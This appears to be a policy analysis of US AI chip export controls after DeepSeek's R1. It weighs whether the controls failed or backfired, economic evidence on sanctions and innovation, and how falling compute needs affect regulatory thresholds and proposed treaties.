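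Critics of the controls often conflate the claim that they failed with the claim that they backfired. The controls failed if Chinese AI is about where it would have been without them, and they backfired if it is further ahead. The second claim requires much more than the first. Liang Wenfeng has said that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 report by Gregory Allen. If that is right, scarcity would have to make a company's methods two to four times as efficient as they would otherwise have been just to offset the extra computing power it needs.

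Allen agrees with the critics that DeepSeek concentrated on methods that suited the H800 because that was the most attractive research open to it. But he points out that they never ask how far China would have got with unrestricted chips, which is the right question. He speculates that China might already be ahead of the United States, since Chinese companies were spending nearly as much as American ones on data centres before the controls.

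Allen adds that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so the chips China didn't get went mostly to American buyers. This redirection adds to China's disadvantage, but the effect is fairly small. Suppose factories make 100 chips, of which China would buy 20 without controls and 10 with them. Everyone else would have 8 times as many chips as China if the other 10 disappeared, and 9 times as many if other buyers got them.

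### DeepSeek's history and its unrestricted rivals

DeepSeek's work before and after the controls can't be compared, because Liang founded the company in 2023, when the first rule was already in force. The nearest substitute is its parent, High-Flyer, a fund that used AI to trade. High-frequency traders compete over billionths of a second and work obsessively on their computing systems. By mid-2022, High-Flyer had spent over 1.2 billion yuan (about $180 million) on two data centres.

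CSIS concludes that the company cared about computing efficiency well before the export controls. That conclusion is fair, although a trading firm mostly wants to reduce delay, which is a different problem from reducing the compute needed to train a model. The skills seem to carry over, since American AI companies told CSIS that they also recruit engineers from high-frequency trading.

Developers with plenty of chips were making similar gains. Amodei writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every leading company regularly finds changes that improve efficiency by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes by 2, and very occasionally by 10. His example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after the original GPT-4 and beat it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price. The comparison is rough, because prices include profit margins and the models came from different companies,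 but it shows that large efficiency gains don't require export controls.

V3 cost about what the trend predicted, or only somewhat less, which suggests that scarcity did not greatly accelerate DeepSeek's research. Most of DeepSeek's methods would have appealed to any developer, which supports the same conclusion. The controls probably had more effect on how DeepSeek's chips communicated than on how much arithmetic its models needed.

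RAND's argument that start-ups with few chips would lead the field if less compute led to better innovation is weak, because those start-ups also lack money and staff. Moderate scarcity might make a company like DeepSeek, which still had thousands of chips, more inventive, even if severe scarcity would badly damage it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) makes a stronger argument. It accepts that necessity made DeepSeek inventive but notes that nobody would advise Meta or OpenAI to give up 90% of their computing resources. If scarcity helped, those companies could impose it on themselves by giving each research team a small budget.

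Distillation is another possible explanation for DeepSeek's low costs. Kyle Chan argued in testimony to Congress in April 2026 that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories' published research contains genuine innovations.

### Economic studies of sanctions and innovation

Economists have studied earlier American restrictions with better comparison groups than DeepSeek's history provides. In 2007 the United States tightened licensing for products with possible military uses exported to China. Officials listed 77 product categories but dropped 18 after public comments and a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported products in the 59 controlled categories with firms that had imported only products in the 18 dropped categories.

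The affected firms' imports of controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5%, and their total imports of those products fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. Their research spending rose 49.1% and their patent applications rose 41.3% compared with the other group. Chinese companies that supplied the controlled products more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies.

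This is good evidence that export controls can cause innovation. However, officials considered military usefulness first when choosing the 18 products, so a Chinese programme to support militarily important industries could have produced some of the same pattern. A firm that spends more on research to replace a part it used to buy may also be worse off, and patent counts don't measure how good the replacement is.

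*Technological Decoupling?*, a 2024 World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, found the opposite effect for the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Chinese companies on the list filed 9.9% fewer patents than similar unlisted companies, or 14.0% fewer after adjusting for quality. The whole fall came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Companies without such ties filed more patents, if anything. According to CSIS, DeepSeek's technical team trained almost entirely in China, so DeepSeek resembles the companies whose patenting did not fall.

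Studies of the U.S. Entity List disagree about its effects. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) found that being placed on the list increased both patents and research spending among companies traded on China's stock markets between 2017 and 2022. *The Impact of the Trade War* (2024) found no significant effect of sanctions in either direction. The results evidently depend on which companies a study includes and what it compares them with.

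The findings agree most clearly on suppliers. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply technology to sanctioned ones, and Liu and colleagues found a large rise among Chinese suppliers of controlled goods. This suggests that chip controls stimulate Chinese chipmaking more than they stimulate efficient algorithms. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* makes that case, citing Huawei founder Ren Zhengfei's claim that he leads a network of over 2,000 companies aiming for more than 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028.

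Little research covers AI itself. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) finds that China's output of AI papers on saving compute and memory grew relative to America's after October 2022. But it compares the number of such papers rather than their share of all AI papers, and China's total output was growing faster. Suppose China went from 1,000 to 2,000 AI papers a quarter and the United States from 1,000 to 1,200, with a tenth of them on efficiency throughout. China's lead in efficiency papers would grow from zero to 80 even though neither country had changed its emphasis.

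Jin and colleagues also counted forks, the copies that developers make of public code, in the weeks around four American policy events. Forks of language-model code rose by 0.143 per repository per week in the Chinese group and by 0.012 in the American group. But they sorted developers by the hour of the day, assigning every fork before 18:00 to China. GitHub's public records use Universal Time, so the Chinese group probably includes forks made during most of Europe's working day. One of the four events was the rule of 2 December 2024, and DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks later, which gave developers another reason to copy such code. The result supports little more than the association that Jin and colleagues describe.

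*Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a conference paper from April 2026, reports that AI benchmark scores rose after successive restrictions on Nvidia's chips. Scores rose after almost any date in those years, so these increases don't show what effect the restrictions had.

### The claim that R1 tested only a faulty rule

Defenders of the controls replied that DeepSeek had bought its H800s legally, so R1 showed a mistake in the 2022 rule rather than a weakness of controls in general. According to CSIS, officials expected the rule to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a 2017 chip, and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design anything better for China. They did not realise that Nvidia could alter finished chips. It turned A100s into A800s by blowing tiny fuses to slow the links between chips, and the H800 needed only minor redesign. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion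 over the following year, though not all were of AI chips.

An export rule that worked as intended would have greatly slowed a company starting from nothing. The V100 does about 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, an eighth of the H800's speed. V3's pre-training took 54 days on 2,048 H800s and would have taken about 14 months on the same number of V100s.

But DeepSeek already had access to High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s, which could have finished V3's pre-training in about five weeks at the fraction of peak speed that V3's run achieved. A100s lack the 8-bit floating-point format that V3's training used, so a real run might have taken longer, but it would have been feasible. Closing the loophole in 2022 would therefore probably not have stopped V3. RAND's argument that controls take time to work, because companies keep the chips they already own, is stronger.

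The 2023 correction also left China with usable chips. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), which appeared two months before R1, concluded from evidence in Tencent's published code that the company had trained a leading model, Hunyuan-Large, on H20s, which the corrected rule allowed. Hunyuan-Large is a more direct test of that rule than R1, and the rule did not prevent Tencent from training it.

The Foundation for American Innovation wrote in January 2025 that the controls had "not yet had an opportunity to fully bite". Because the performance limit stays fixed while chips improve, the foundation expected the American hardware lead to keep growing as China's stockpiles aged. By most estimates, the compute gap seems to have grown since then, but the capability lag did not grow through most of 2026.

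Defenders can explain this too, since Chinese companies could rent advanced chips abroad until November 2026 and kept getting smuggled ones. Each explanation is reasonable, but if every disappointing result is blamed only on the latest loophole, no result could count against the policy. A fair evaluation has to include the leaks and delays that are likely when a real government carries out the policy. Now that the rule on overseas data centres is in force, defenders could make their position testable by predicting how much the lag will grow and by when.

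### The claim that efficiency makes compute more valuable

Amodei and the Foundation for American Innovation drew the opposite conclusion to Brookings. Amodei argued that companies use efficiency gains to build better models instead of cutting their computing bills, because a more intelligent model is worth so much. The Foundation for American Innovation compared DeepSeek's methods to a trick that lets Henry Ford's cars go ten times as far on the same fuel, which would make large oil reserves more valuable.

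Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. If better methods cut the compute needed for each unit of AI work by a factor of *g*, and prices fall in proportion, then

total compute used changes by a factor of *g*^(ε − 1)

With a tenfold efficiency gain and an elasticity of 1.5, total use of compute rises 3.2-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it falls by more than two-thirds. CSIS cites evidence of strong demand, including a rise in the price of renting H100s from Amazon after DeepSeek's release and plans by the four largest American data centre builders to spend nearly 50% more in 2025. Those companies had probably planned much of that increase before the release. DeepSeek's experience in November 2026 is more convincing evidence, because its efficient models attracted so many users that it ran short of compute.

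The claim about demand looks right, but it doesn't prove that controls matter more. In the fuel example, a country with 100 barrels and one with 10 can both drive ten times as far after the invention. The country with more oil gains more if every extra mile is valuable. But if both only want to reach a city 500 miles away, the invention may do more for the country with less oil, because the other could already get there.

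Amodei also thought several companies could make good reasoning models in early 2025 only because reinforcement learning was new and still cheap. He expected this to end rapidly as spending on reinforcement learning rose from about $1 million to hundreds of millions. That prediction has not held up well, since Chinese reasoning models were probably still only three to eight months behind for most of 2026.

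### Four aims and what would count as success

Part of the disagreement over R1 comes from different ideas of what the controls are for:

| Aim | Result that would count as success | What R1 showed |
|---|---|---|
| Deny the frontier | No Chinese model equals the best American models of its time | Little, because o1 was already months old |
| Delay Chinese progress | The lag is longer than it would be without controls | Little, because one release cannot reveal a trend |
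| Limit wide deployment | Chinese companies can run far fewer copies of their models | Almost nothing about the number of users DeepSeek could serve |
| Slow dangerous capabilities | A given capability arrives late enough for others to prepare | A bad sign, because R1 took only months |

**Denying the frontier.** Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and would probably happen in 2026 or 2027. He wanted controls to keep China from getting that many. He didn't expect them to stop a purchase of tens of thousands, because he thought a country could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. SemiAnalysis estimates that smuggled chips are equal to about a million H100s. If that is roughly right, far more chips are getting past the controls than Amodei thought likely.

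A steady lag of six or seven months could mean that export controls did nothing to delay China's progress, or that they stopped China from catching up. It is hard to tell which, because no one can observe the lag that would have existed without the controls. The best available test is whether the lag grows when the compute gap grows.

How well export controls limit AI deployment in China depends on the country's total stock of chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Huawei planned to ship only a quarter as many of its newest accelerator that year, each with roughly the arithmetic speed of an H200. DeepSeek's usage limits suggest that the controls have had some success, as do its outages and halt to new sign-ups after R1's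 release. DeepSeek blamed the early outages on cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks a shortage of computing capacity is far more likely.

**Slowing dangerous capabilities.** Controls do worst by this standard, because they only delay a rival whose methods keep improving. A tenfold cut in compute delays a rival by about two years if its methods become three times as efficient each year, or by one year if they become ten times as efficient. Better domestic chips would shorten both delays. The Foundation for American Innovation supports the controls but agrees that models as capable as those of 2024 "will diffuse by default". It concludes that governments should prepare defences instead of trying to keep such models from spreading. The value of a year or two's delay depends largely on whether anyone uses it to build those defences.

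Chip controls also don't help once a developer publishes a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take tens of thousands of chips, but a few are enough to run it.

### Compute thresholds in laws and treaties

Falling compute requirements also affect laws that use training compute to identify risky models. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 American executive order, since withdrawn, required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP. R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, fell below both thresholds while matching o1, which probably exceeded the European threshold. Judging by Jared Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models of 2026 would also have fallen below the American threshold.

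Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects that fixed thresholds also cover too many models. The frontier moves quickly, so a threshold set for today's best models will soon cover ordinary models from small companies that can't afford to comply. The same threshold can cover ordinary but wasteful models while missing efficient, dangerous ones. Ball would regulate frontier companies and include everything they develop. That avoids arguments over individual models, but regulators would need to know which companies to watch, and CSIS's March 2025 report notes that few people in the West had heard of DeepSeek six months earlier.

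Thresholds matter even more in proposals for a treaty to halt or slow AI development. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers an agreement that would ban training runs above some amount of compute and move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. Algorithmic progress would undermine this agreement because governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and dangerous models would eventually become trainable on groups of chips too small to monitor. Barnett rates this progress as almost impossible to reverse, since people cannot be made to forget a method they know.

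How soon that would happen depends on the rate of progress, which Barnett estimates at between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10^26 FLOP today. At the speed V3's training achieved, 100 H100s can do about 10^24 FLOP in a year, and a single H100 about 10^22.

| Hardware running for a year | Methods improve 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
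| 100 H100s | 4.2 years until it is enough | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| One H100 | 8.4 years | 4.0 years | 2.2 years |

The shortest times are probably too pessimistic. The 60-fold estimate comes from catch-up progress, which includes distillation from ever stronger models, and a halt would stop the development of those models. Many known improvements also help most in large training runs, which the treaty would ban. Even so, Barnett thinks a halt lasting more than a few months would probably require restrictions on AI research as well as on chips. Governments would find the research restrictions hard to enforce, and harder still if AI systems could do the research themselves.

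Barnett also wants governments to keep chip production concentrated in a few places, partly through export controls on chipmaking equipment. But the evidence on Chinese suppliers suggests that such controls could push China to build a separate chip industry and so leave inspectors with more factories to monitor.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, are more optimistic. They propose fitting AI chips with a secure processor that can prove what the chip is doing and, if governments agree, block forbidden uses. They accept that reaching a given capability will take less and less compute. But they argue that the methods that reduce the compute needed also improve the largest models, so developers with the most compute should stay ahead and can use their stronger models to build defences. They conclude that governing the "ever-moving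 frontier" will probably be enough, with countries renegotiating the thresholds as the technology changes.

This answers Ball's concern better than Barnett's, because it assumes that developers keep training stronger models. Under a halt, nobody may train the stronger models that would provide the defences, while everyone else gradually catches up with the last permitted ones. The reply also assumes that a stronger model can protect people from a weaker one, which seems plausible for cyberattacks but less certain for engineered diseases, where an attacker may need to succeed only once. Aarne and Petrie can't rule out that small amounts of compute will become a serious threat. They also admit that a country with its own chip factories could make chips without the secure processor.
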